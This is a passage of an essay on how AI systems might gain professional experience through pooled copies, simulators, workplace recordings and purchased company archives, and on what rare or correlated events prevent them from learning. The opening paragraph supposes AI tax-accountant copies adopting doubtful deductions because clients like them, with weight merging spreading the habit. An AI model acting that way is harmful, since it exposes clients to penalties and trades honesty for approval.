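Merging weights could spread such a habit to every copy, including those that had never worked with that operator. For example, some copies of an AI tax accountant might discover that clients are happier when they claim doubtful deductions. Audits come years later, if at all, so the early records would show satisfied clients and no penalties. An algorithm that looked for successful cases would recommend the habit to every copy.

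Bad habits spread through human professions too, but more slowly, and firms that do things differently provide a comparison. A developer could keep some of that protection by sending each update to a small group of copies first and leaving the rest unchanged. But the developer would catch the tax accountant's habit only if it waited for the audits, and that would sacrifice much of the speed that makes pooling attractive.

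## Experiments with simulated practice

An AI tax accountant wouldn't have to wait years for real audits if it could practise against a simulated tax office that ruled on each return within seconds. In games, AI systems already get a whole career's worth of practice in hours. AlphaZero played 21 million games in training, and *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) calculates that a professional playing five a day would need 11,500 years to play that many.

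In the formula N / (r × C) + D, a simulator raises r, because each copy can take on as many cases as its computer can run. It also shrinks D, because simulated verdicts arrive immediately. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that AI is now held back mainly by slow and expensive practice, rather than by its learning algorithms. For example, a single action in machine-learning engineering can take days, and scientists can take months to check a result.

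To be useful, the simulated tax office would have to apply the rules as the real one does. The AI would also need a score for each attempt, such as the tax and penalties the client pays, and it would need to be able to replay the same return many times, changing only one deduction.

Replay helps because luck makes it hard to see the effect of any one decision. Suppose a new style of opening statement raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. No two real trials are alike, so she would need about 1,600 trials with each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If a simulator could rerun a trial with the same jurors, witnesses and chance events, she could see whether the new opening changed that verdict.

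### Replayability and computer use

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel says he thinks AI got better at programming much faster than at operating websites and office programs because programming tasks are easier to replay. Both kinds of work are easy to check, he notes, since an online order either went through or didn't. But a developer can have a thousand agents attempt the same missing feature in identical copies of a software project, while Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents attempting the same purchase. Patel calls programming more "grindable" and predicts that computer use will improve quickly once AI can build faithful copies of common applications.

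AI has quickly become better at using computers. In 2024, the best AI completed about 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of this skill. Kimi K2.6 later reached 73.1%, just above the human score of 72.4%, according to gentic.news' *Agents that can actually drive your computer*. The successor test has 108 longer tasks, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* lists Claude Opus 5 as the leader, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed, compared with 18.2% for Claude Opus 4.7. But another run of Opus 5 at the same effort setting scored 31.4%, and Steel.dev, which collects the scores, warns that the test's two releases differ in tasks and grading.

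In OpenAI's figures, the average share of checkpoints passed in OSWorld 2.0's offline computer-use tasks rose from 65.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.6% with GPT-6 Astra, closing 20% of the gap to a perfect score. On the coding tests DeepSWE, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra closed 5%, 11% and 33% of the gap that GPT-5.6 Sol had left. By September 2026, then, computer use was no longer clearly improving more slowly than coding.

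This fits Patel's prediction, because developers now make practice copies in bulk. *Echoverse* (2026), a Microsoft report, describes recent methods that produce hundreds of simulated applications and thousands of checkable tasks. But it would also fit if AI had just lacked examples of people using computers. Standard Intelligence trained its computer-use model on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings, whereas developers had previously relied on screenshots annotated by contractors. Snorkel AI also finds that agents lose track of information that isn't on the screen and almost never finish the longest tasks, which looks more like a memory problem. To isolate the effect of replay, a company would have to train two models on the same amount of practice and let only one repeat situations.

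### Two hours of Atari

Atari games are the most closed world in these experiments, and the AI doesn't need a ready-made simulator for them. Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero learns its own model of how a game works from two hours of play. One network condenses the screen into a set of numbers. Another predicts how those numbers will change after each possible action, and others estimate the points that will follow. Before each move, EfficientZero uses this model to explore possible continuations, then trains itself to prefer the moves that turned out best.

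After two hours of practice on each of 26 games, EfficientZero's median score was 109% of the score of human players with the same amount of practice, and it beat them at 14 games. An earlier system, DQN, needed about 925 hours per game to reach a median of 96%. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) raised the two-hour median to 129%.

The gain depended heavily on how accurate the learned model was. Ye and colleagues trained the model so that the state it predicted matched the state computed from the real next screen. Without this step, the median fell from 109% to 34%.

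A simulation does not have to get every detail right. In Pong, a player who stands still will miss the ball, but it is hard to predict exactly when. EfficientZero therefore predicts the total points over the next few steps instead of the timing of each point. Similarly, a simulated trial might be useful even if it doesn't predict exactly when a juror makes up her mind.

EfficientZero is scored on the same game it has practised, so its skills don't have to transfer to a different task. It and its successor still did badly at games that require long exploration, because practice in a learned model can't reveal parts of the game the AI has never reached.

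### Roads, drones and operating theatres

Driving has written rules and fairly predictable physics, but human drivers are harder to predict. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple filled simulated roads with copies of one driving AI, which learned without recordings of human drivers. A single machine with eight chips simulated 42 years of driving per hour. After practising for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, the AI averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. It also beat earlier systems in scenarios recorded from real traffic, but none of these tests involved a real car.

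Companies also use simulators for events too rare or dangerous to practise on the road. In February 2026, Waymo described a learned world model that generates realistic camera images and laser-sensor readings, including scenes with a tornado or an elephant. Waymo gave no figure for how much this practice reduces real crashes. Its cars had trouble in freeway construction zones later that year, which suggests that extensive simulated driving hadn't prepared them for a fairly ordinary hazard.

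Drone racing offers a much clearer measurement of transfer. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, in *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), trained an AI pilot in a simulator for about 50 minutes. They then flew the real drone briefly, recorded where its behavior differed from the simulation, and corrected the simulator. After further practice in the corrected version, the AI won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. But a light drone on a fixed course has much simpler physics than a patient's abdomen.

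For robots that handle objects, researchers can train a simulator on video. Import AI (2025) reports that practice data from Ctrl-World, one such simulator, improved robots' ability to follow instructions by 44.7% on average. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) explains that developers want such tools because each new task takes a lot of manual effort, and physical failures are slow to find and costly to recover from.

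Human surgeons already benefit from simulated practice. In 2002, Neal Seymour and colleagues randomly assigned 16 trainees to standard training with or without a virtual-reality simulator. During real gallbladder operations, the trainees who had used the simulator worked 29% faster and made about a sixth as many errors. The simulator showed simple geometric shapes rather than anatomy, so it can only have taught hand control. A robot could probably learn hand control in simulation too, and still not know what to do when an artery is in an unexpected place.

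### Office software, shops and patients

A developer may not need to build a working copy of an office program. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, had a language model predict what a website would show after each click, guided by recordings of similar sessions. On WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, agents that had practised on the predicted pages beat the alternatives by more than 30%. In other environments, where ordinary practice was feasible, agents that used only predicted responses did about as well as agents that practised normally. But WebArena is artificial, so these results measure transfer from one simulation to another.

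Snorkel AI has built simulated workplaces in which the best models complete 46% of the tasks in law, 31% in insurance underwriting and 25% in finance. Developers could use these workplaces for practice as well as testing, but they would have to track the AI's performance at a real firm to find out whether the practice had helped.

Two vending experiments suggest how different running a simulated business can be from running a real one. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had AI models run a simulated vending machine, with demand calculated from prices, weather and the day of the week. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned $500 into about $2,200 on average, while the one human participant ended with about $840. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a real office shop that spring, it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts,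 whereas the simulated customers had never argued, and it sold metal cubes below cost because people had asked for them.

Neither model had trained in the simulator, so this didn't test whether practice helps. Newer models with better tools later made the shop mostly profitable. But the simulation had no customers who haggle, so an AI couldn't have learned to handle them there, even with a million days of practice.

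Simulated patients have a similar limitation. Junkai Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University built *Agent Hospital* (2024), in which language models play the patients, nurses and doctors. An AI doctor treated about 10,000 patients, which they say could take a human more than two years, and kept notes on its successes and mistakes. It then correctly answered 93% of a set of medical exam questions about respiratory diseases, but this doesn't show how well it would treat real patients. The simulated illnesses came from existing written medical knowledge, so the practice could help the AI apply that knowledge but couldn't reveal a symptom missing from the textbooks.

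### Dreaming

Patel also proposes "dreaming," in which an AI practices in simulations it builds itself. After a long session with a user, the AI would write simulations of that user's work, try different strategies in them, and reinforce those that succeed. This would change its weights, whereas today's coding assistants only write a summary when their context fills up. The method would use enormous amounts of computing power to reduce how much real experience the AI needs. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel describes it as speculative, since the world is much harder to simulate than a board game.

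Some of the parts needed for simulated practice already exist. Snowflake's Agent World Model has a language model write whole practice environments. If the code fails to run, the model is given the error message and tries again, up to five times. In Microsoft's *Echoverse*, an agent has to complete each generated task in the simulated application before the task can be used for training. These checks catch environments that don't work, but an environment that runs perfectly can still misrepresent the work it simulates.

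Induction Labs has gone further by letting a model choose what to explore. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the company's method reached up to five times more varied situations in a terminal, the text window through which programmers command a computer. The company used the results to train a world model that simulates the terminal, with no human-supervised data at that stage. This model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a test it hadn't trained on. The result is about the simulator and doesn't show whether an AI would work better after practising in it. A terminal also responds to every command immediately and for free, so an AI can easily discover its mistakes.

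Feedback from a real tax office is harder to get. If an AI wrongly believes a deduction is legal, it will probably write a simulated tax office that allows it, and a million rehearsals would then strengthen the mistake.

### The big world hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls synthetic data "a big mistake". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any mind in it, partly because it contains so many other minds. They argue that every simulator is therefore a tiny approximation, and that an AI has to keep learning from whichever part of the world it is in. Sutton gives the example that he cares what the investors interviewing him are thinking, and he couldn't learn that from a simulation.

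Reed has a related worry about information that markets and people have yet to reveal, which he illustrates with the board game Twilight Imperium. Games last about 12 hours, so he plays rarely and spends weeks preparing, but his opponents make his plans useless within about five minutes. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that has improved itself in isolation. Reed also quotes the AI researcher Herbie Bradley, who warns against treating AI companies as a "black box separate from the world" where AI can improve without outside help.

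Reed's preparation isn't much like simulated practice, however. He reads advice and plans alone, while an AI could play millions of games against opponents with very different styles. It still wouldn't know its next opponent's style in advance, but it would have practised working it out.

Sutton's hypothesis applies to senior professionals too. An experienced trial lawyer's idea of how jurors think is also a crude approximation, and an AI only has to match that approximation. Her advantage over a simulator is that real juries have been correcting her for twenty years.

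Javed objects to simulators that improve only when human engineers notice a fault, as he assumes happened with self-driving cars, but he doesn't reject simulation itself. He wants agents to learn models of the world from their own experience and repair them whenever a prediction fails. Researchers are starting to automate such repairs. *PROWL* (Cameron, 2026) describes agents that search games and simulators for situations that a world model predicts wrongly. *AutoWorldModel-Bench* tests whether AI coding agents can improve world models of games by themselves.

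An AI could test transfer in a profession by predicting the results of real cases before seeing them. Let M be the number of new real cases it needs to build and correct the simulator, and k the number of times it has to wait for new outcomes. The total time is then roughly

M / (r × C) + k × D

plus the time spent practising. Here r counts only the real cases each copy gets per year. M may be far smaller than N, the number of cases the AI would need if it learned from real work alone. But the AI would still have to wait for each round of verdicts, however fast it practised.

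The AI could avoid much of that wait by testing whether the simulator predicts old verdicts that were withheld from it. This works as long as jurors haven't changed much and the archive includes what influenced them. The AI could also pay volunteers to sit on mock juries, as lawyers already do, and get an answer within days.

### The eight jobs, from easiest to hardest to simulate

This ranking is a judgment based on how faithfully a simulator could reproduce the work, how clearly it could score the result and how quickly real outcomes could correct it. Radiologists rank high because interpreting an old scan doesn't change it, so an AI can read the same scan a thousand times and compare each reading with the patient's eventual diagnosis. Past prices are plentiful and profits are easy to count, but portfolio managers still rank below trial lawyers because an AI can quickly test an argument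 on a mock jury and has no similar way to test whether a strategy will work in future markets.

| Rank | Job | What a simulator could supply | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software engineer | Real code, with tests that score it | How users react, and which designs cause trouble years later |
| 2 | Radiologist | Real scans with known diagnoses | Patients nobody followed up, and very rare diseases |
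| 3 | Tax accountant | Written rules and invented taxpayers | How inspectors treat grey areas |
| 4 | Electrician | Circuit physics, wiring rules and virtual buildings | Undocumented alterations, and the feel of old fittings |
| 5 | Surgeon | Instrument control, and anatomy from scans | How living tissue tears, bleeds and heals |
| 6 | Trial lawyer | Court procedure, with AI playing witnesses and jurors | What persuades a particular judge or jury |
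| 7 | Portfolio manager | Past prices, for trades too small to move them | How other investors respond to large trades and new conditions |
| 8 | Chief executive | Company accounts, with AI playing staff and rivals | What staff conceal, what rivals plan and what customers will want |

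## Workplace recordings as training data

AI can also learn a job from recordings of people doing it. According to Forethought's paper, if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have 300 years of experience of that job within four months. The exact total is 4,000 months, or 333 years, which is almost 17 careers of 20 years each.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that comes to about 667,000 hours of recordings per job. If an AI company paid each person $20 an hour on top of their normal wages, recording one job would cost about $13 million. Recording all 923 occupations in Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* would cost about $12 billion, which the largest AI companies could afford.

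The calculation assumes that the whole world works together to collect the data quickly, that a camera captures what matters, and that an AI learns about as much from watching a job as a person learns from doing it. A recording shows a surgeon stopping halfway through a cut, but not what she noticed. She could narrate her work, but experts can't always explain their decisions. Klein's fire lieutenant, for example, couldn't have explained why he ordered his crew out.

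### Three centuries in four-month pieces

The 333 years would consist of 1,000 fragments, and no fragment would follow a case for longer than four months. Suppose a professional starts s cases a month, each case lasts L months and the recording lasts W months. The recording then contains

s × (W − L)

cases from beginning to end if L is less than W, and none otherwise. An accountant who starts 20 tax returns a month and takes two weeks over each would leave 70 complete cases, so 1,000 accountants would leave 70,000. If a legal dispute lasts 18 months, 1,000 lawyers would leave none.

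The AI would still see every stage of a dispute, because different lawyers would be at different stages. A forester can similarly learn how oaks grow by looking at trees of different ages in one afternoon. But if a careless letter in month two ruins the negotiations in month 14, no recording would include both. The recordings would also leave out outcomes that arrive years later.

An AI company could record people for longer, but recording the whole of an 18-month dispute takes 18 months. It could instead combine the recordings with the firm's old emails and case files, which cover many years but leave out most of what people said aloud.

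### Experts who work for AI companies

Much of the professional data that AI companies buy comes from experts who produce it specially for them. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on the year before. About 91% came from developers of AI models, and Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) says that Mercor has more than five million experts in its network. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters offer civil rights lawyers up to $400 an hour and software engineers up to $120.

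Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. If the average pay were $100 an hour, which is only a guess, Mercor's customers bought about four million hours of expert work in six months. Recording 1,000 people in each of six jobs would produce about as many hours. But work done for an AI company can leave out parts of the real job, such as a client who changes his mind while a lawyer is drafting his contract.

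OpenAI's Project Mercury shows what this kind of data can add. *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers’ workload* (El Chmouri, 2025) reports that OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, which are spreadsheets that forecast a company's finances. Datamation's *OpenAI Pays Ex-Bankers to Replace Wall Street With AI* explains that public financial data lacks the formulas that link the numbers in a real model, and that banks keep their deal files private. OpenAI couldn't find or buy this material, so it had the bankers recreate it.

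The project targeted the work of junior bankers, and experts told Fortune (2025) that it didn't necessarily mean fewer jobs yet. A senior banker might tell a client to walk away from a deal because the other side's chief executive keeps avoiding a question, and an AI wouldn't learn to do that from the spreadsheet.

OpenAI has also asked contractors to upload real work from past and current jobs, along with the request that led to it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* says the uploads are for both training and evaluation, while Hills, in *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real Past Work Samples*, mentions only evaluation. The uploads contain the request and the finished work, but not the abandoned drafts and phone calls in between.

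### Buying a company's old messages

Company archives include more of those steps, because people discuss their work as they do it. In August 2026, Google outbid Mercor for the records of Spirit Airlines, which had shut down in May. For $10 million, Google would get about 100 million emails and 500 million Teams messages, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). That is less than two cents per message. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google wants to use the records to improve its AI models.

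SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups close down, has handled more than 150 sales of code and workplace data. One founder expected about $15,000 for his company's messages and documents. Brokers are also offering other companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

Surge AI turns such records into practice environments for AI agents. Nick Heiner, who leads that work, says a Slack history with deep and varied conversations can be worth more than another company's Slack, email and calendars combined. Newsroom America notes that no company has published a test of whether real workplace data trains AI better than the alternatives. The prices therefore reflect what buyers hope the data will do.

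Many of these archives also come from companies that failed. An AI that only imitated the managers of a bankrupt airline would copy decisions that may have helped to bankrupt it. A more intelligent AI, knowing that the airline failed, could learn from the managers' mistakes.

### Meta records its staff

In spring 2026, Meta tried something close to Forethought's proposal, without the head cameras. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots, according to HR Grapevine (2026). Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was working towards agents that "primarily do the work" while people direct and review them.

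Meta's staff in the United States couldn't opt out of its programme to record their activity as AI training data. Meta announced the programme after layoffs of roughly 10% of its workforce, TechTarget reports, and some employees suspected they were training their replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Employees also worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

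Later that month, Meta suspended the programme because it had left sensitive data exposed, according to *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026). An engineer had found that people throughout the company could see the data, including private conversations. The programme was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any AI on the recordings.

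Meta mainly wanted to teach AI basic computer skills, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Recording how senior professionals make decisions would be harder, even if they were willing. A manager would probably pause the recording before making the decisions most useful for training, such as whom to dismiss or how much to offer for a rival company.

### What records taught new customer-service agents

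Customer service provides the best evidence that an AI can learn experienced workers' know-how from records. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a business-software company by text chat. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet.

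The assistant had learned from past chats, which its developer had labelled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long that took and whether the agent was a top performer. During a new chat, the assistant suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least experienced and least skilled agents improved by about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best and most experienced agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

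Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions. The AI could find useful patterns in top performers' chats, so the company didn't have to ask them to explain what they did.

This is encouraging for Davidson's proposal, but customer-service chats are unusually good records. Customer and agent type everything they tell each other, the chat usually ends within about an hour, and the agent soon knows whether the problem is solved. Records of a lawyer advising a client to settle have none of these advantages. The assistant also saved new agents about four months of learning, a small part of the ten or more years it takes to reach senior-level competence.

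The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared in the old chats often enough for the AI to learn from them. The AI had few examples of the rarest problems, for which senior professionals are most valuable.

The assistant ran on a much older language model than today's, and a superintelligent AI could presumably learn far more from the same chats. But the study measured people who used AI suggestions, so we can't infer from it how well an AI would have done the job alone.

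### Why firms, clients and employees refuse

Firms worry most about their trade secrets, but the investor Tom Chavez thinks they don't worry enough. *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore* (Chavez, 2026) compares today's confident executives with the media companies he begged, two decades ago, not to hand over their digital advertising space. Firms that buy AI services may also wonder who else benefits. Foody says that what Mercor learns from working with AI companies makes it better at serving other businesses, and vice versa.

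Even a firm willing to share its records may not control them. McLaughlin and Palazzolo report in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Salesforce, which owns Slack, blocked other software companies from searching or storing Slack messages, even with the customer's permission.

Clients have separate rights. Legal privilege protects confidential conversations between lawyers and clients from disclosure in court, and it belongs to the client. A law firm that sold recordings of those conversations could expose its clients' secrets to their opponents. Hospitals can remove patients' names, but an unusual enough illness may still identify someone. AI companies rely on contractors to recognise and remove confidential material from the old work they upload. Legal experts consider this a serious risk, according to Storyboard18.

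The Spirit sale suggests that some objections can be overcome within months. *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the flight attendants' union sued and 121 members of Congress criticised the deal. Google then agreed to remove identifying details, let an independent assessor check the result, and exclude several kinds of record. The union withdrew its objection on 9 November, and a judge approved the sale eight days later.

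But safety and disciplinary records were among those excluded, and these often describe what went wrong and who was responsible. Leaving them out protects the staff but also removes some of the feedback the AI would need to tell good work from bad.

Fear of replacement may be a weaker barrier than it looks. The United States has more than a million lawyers, so an AI company could recruit 1,000 even if 99.9% refused. A lawyer who turns down the money doesn't protect her job unless nearly everyone else does the same. Refusing works much better when only a few people have the knowledge an AI needs. If an AI has to shadow the one accountant who understands a company's overseas subsidiaries, she can delay it on her own.

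### Higher prices and one-firm models

Forethought's proposal to pay firms high prices for workplace recordings could work for a tax practice that earns an extra $2 million a year from its methods. If an AI that learned these methods could bring 1,000 other practices $100,000 a year each, the methods would be worth $100 million a year to them, and the AI company could pay the original practice generously.

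Current offers are much less tempting. A one-off payment of $1.8 million is less than one year of that practice's extra earnings, so such offers will mostly attract firms with little to lose. Some owners would refuse any offer because they want to keep running their business. Paying a firm also doesn't secure its clients' consent.

The alternative is to train an AI for one firm only. Foody describes companies doing this by taking an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and training it further on their own work. According to 茄子, Mercor expects less than a third of its revenue to come from developers of general AI models by 2030, which suggests Mercor thinks such arrangements will become common.

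Suppose an AI that learns from only one firm needs experience of 100 trials, and the firm has 20 a year. Not counting the wait for verdicts, that would take five years, compared with about a week for the thousand pooled copies in the earlier example. If a shared model already supplied 60% of the know-how, in line with Catrinescu's assumption that 40% is specific to one firm, the AI would need only 40 trials, which would take two years. At a small firm with two trials a year, those 40 trials would take 20 years.

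An AI that learns from only one firm would have the most trouble with rare cases. If each firm encounters a certain kind of fraud once in 20 years, an AI that learns from 1,000 firms would get about 50 examples a year, while an AI that learns from one firm would get its first after 20 years on average. Firms that don't compete, such as accounting firms in different cities, could reduce this problem by sharing an AI that their rivals can't use.

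### Which jobs leave a usable record

An AI learns most from a record that includes what the professional knew, what she did and what happened afterwards. The ratings below are judgments about the records each job already produces.

| Job | Usable record today | What the job already leaves behind | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | High | Every code change, with reviews and test results | Designs the team rejected in conversation |
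| Radiologist | High | Scans, reports and many later diagnoses | What the radiologist looked at and dismissed |
| Tax accountant | Fairly high | Returns, working papers and letters from the tax office | Deductions the accountant talked a client out of |
| Surgeon | Medium | Video of many keyhole and robot-assisted operations | How the tissue felt, and most open operations |
| Portfolio manager | Medium | The time, size and price of every trade | Trades considered but not made, and the reasons |
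| Trial lawyer | Medium | Court filings and transcripts | Private advice, settlement talks and jurors' reactions |
| Chief executive | Low | Board papers, emails and company accounts | Private conversations and doubts |
| Electrician | Low | Invoices, certificates and a few photographs | Almost all of the work itself |

Tests of AI show a similar pattern. Among the occupations Mercor examined, tests covered 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Tests are easier to build from work that people already do in files, though these counts don't measure records directly.

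New recordings would help some jobs much more than others. Electricians leave few records of their work, but a head camera could capture most of what they see and do, and many of their jobs last less than a day. Four months of recordings from 1,000 electricians would contain a very large number of complete jobs. Chief executives leave years of email, but each runs a different company, and much of what an AI would need to learn happens in meetings where nobody would allow a camera.

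## What no number of copies can learn before events happen

If 1,000 radiologists recorded four months of their work, the recordings would include about 17 cases of a condition that appears in one scan in 100,000. If 1,000 portfolio managers did the same in a calm year, their recordings wouldn't include any market crashes, and recording a million managers wouldn't help. Rare diseases strike patients separately, so an AI sees more cases when more copies of it are looking. Every copy experiences a market crash at the same time, so adding copies doesn't increase the number of crashes the AI can learn from.

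### One scan in 100,000 and one recession in eight years

A radiologist who reads 5,000 scans a year will see a condition that appears in one of every 100,000 scans about once in 20 years. About 37% of radiologists who work at that pace for 20 years will never see it. Ten thousand copies of an AI working at the same pace would read 50 million scans a year and see about 500 cases. If they pooled their lessons, each copy could soon know the condition better than any human does.

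Even with many copies, the AI can run out of patients to learn from. If a disease strikes 20 people a year worldwide, the AI gets at most 20 cases a year.

Now suppose that a recession begins every eight years on average and is equally likely to begin at any time. The chance that at least one begins in a given year is

1 − e^(−1/8) ≈ 12%

The number of copies doesn't appear in this formula.

| Copies | Cases of the rare condition per year | Chance that a recession begins that year |
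|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 100 | 5 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 12% |

On average, the AI would wait eight years for its first recession and 24 years for its third, however fast it could think.

Human professionals also have to wait for events to happen. At this rate, a portfolio manager with 20 years' experience has lived through two or three recessions. A ten-year career has a 29% chance of including no recession, and in that case nobody else who started at the same time has seen one either. To match a senior manager, an AI therefore needs to learn as much about recessions as the manager learned from two or three, and it can start with everything people have written about earlier ones.

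A recession also contains many separate smaller events. During one downturn, 10,000 copies could each watch a different group of clients panic and learn which kinds of phone call calmed them. Afterward they would know a great deal about that recession, but be unsure which lessons apply to one with high inflation or a banking collapse.

### Ten thousand copies, about twenty observers

Most experience lies somewhere between the scan and the recession. Two copies at different law firms see different clients but the same new statute and the same property slump. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent observers such a group is worth, known as its effective sample size:

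n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between any two copies' experiences, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With ρ = 0.05, 10,000 copies are equivalent to 10,000 / 500.95, or about 20, independent observers. A hundred copies are equivalent to about 17, and even a million can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If a single observation has variance σ², the average of n correlated observations has variance

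(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent observations has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size.

This derivation assumes that every copy's observations vary equally and every pair of copies has the same correlation. Correlations between real copies would differ, since two copies at the same bank would see more of the same things than a copy in Leeds and a copy in Ohio. The 0.05 is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If ρ were 0.001, the 10,000 copies would provide as much information as about 900 independent observers.

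The formula also applies only when the copies are estimating an average, such as how much money clients withdraw in a crash. If this crash is mild, all the copies will underestimate. But suppose they want to know whether a phone call reduces withdrawals, and half of them call their clients. The mildness of the crash affects both halves about equally and largely cancels out of the comparison, so the copies count as roughly 10,000 independent observers. They still can't tell whether phone calls would work as well in a worse crash. For that they need another crash, which would add as many as 20 independent observers, while another 10,000 copies would add almost none.

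### Decisions that take ten years to judge

Slow feedback limits learning even when there are many separate cases. A thousand copies of an AI builder could supervise a thousand flat roofs this spring, all sealed with a new material. If 1% of the roofs leaked each year, the copies would have about ten leaks to study by next spring, while a builder supervising one roof would probably have none. But if the material crumbles in its twelfth year, nobody will learn that from these roofs until then.

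Investments add luck to the delay. Suppose a strategy beats the market by two percentage points a year on average, while its yearly results typically vary by ten points around that average. After T years, the uncertainty in the measured average is

10 / √T

percentage points. For the two-point advantage to be twice as large as the uncertainty, T has to be 100. Copies that follow the same strategy buy the same shares and get the same results, so they don't shorten the century. Copies could test a hundred unrelated strategies at once, but some bad strategies would then look good by chance.

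No portfolio manager has waited 100 years to check her strategy either, so an AI could match her results without doing so.

### Lessons that expire and rivals that adapt

According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, learning in an environment that keeps changing and never resets is a known open problem in reinforcement learning. Businesses and election campaigns operate in this kind of environment. By the time a candidate learns whether a message worked, voters care about other things.

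A simple model shows how much this can cost. Suppose the lessons of a recession lose half their value every ten years, as banks, laws and technology change. With a recession every eight years, a learner who remembered everything would have, on average, lessons worth

(1/8) × (10 / ln 2) ≈ 1.8

fresh recessions. Older records would barely raise that figure, however many centuries they covered. If the lessons took 50 years to lose half their value, the total would be about nine. A senior professional's memories go out of date in the same way, so rapid change also lowers the standard that an AI has to reach.

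Sometimes the world changes because other people respond to the learner. In October 1987, the main American share index fell by more than a fifth in one day. Many large funds were using portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling whenever prices fell, and a presidential commission later concluded that their selling had deepened the crash. The strategy was new, so even perfect records of earlier crashes wouldn't have included one in which so many funds used it.

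Ten thousand copies of an AI portfolio manager could cause the same problem on a larger scale, because they would tend to sell at the same moment for the same reason. They would have studied only prices from a market without them in it. Reed's argument that some data doesn't exist until people react is strongest here. An AI trial lawyer would have a similar difficulty once opposing lawyers learned how it argues.

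Forecasts can also change the events they predict. If a widely trusted AI announced that a bank would probably fail, customers would withdraw their money, and the bank might fail because of the announcement. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that people often make predictions to shape the future.

### Near misses and imagined histories

Organisations had to learn from very few events long before AI. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes how they do it. They get more out of each event by examining many details and considering several interpretations. They also study events that nearly happened and imagine how things might have gone differently.

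An AI could do all of this on a scale that no organisation can afford. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, lists 34 between 1854 and 2020. A thousand copies could study each one, some following a single bank week by week and others comparing newspaper predictions with what happened. Even a well-read senior portfolio manager has studied only a few recessions this closely. But the older records leave out much of what happened, and many of those recessions happened under banking rules that no longer exist.

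Near misses provide more data where accidents are rare. If funds nearly collapse ten times for every actual collapse, an AI that studies both has eleven times as many cases as one that studies only collapses. But it still has to decide what a near miss means. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), people can interpret the same near miss as proof that their precautions work or as a warning that they don't. For example, a pilot who avoids a collision at the last second shows both that collisions are likely and that pilots can avoid them.

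Better reasoning would help an AI choose between these readings, but the AI would also need some real accidents for comparison. If clerical errors cause funds to nearly collapse but fraud causes the actual collapses, an AI that studied a thousand near misses would learn to look for clerical errors instead of fraud.

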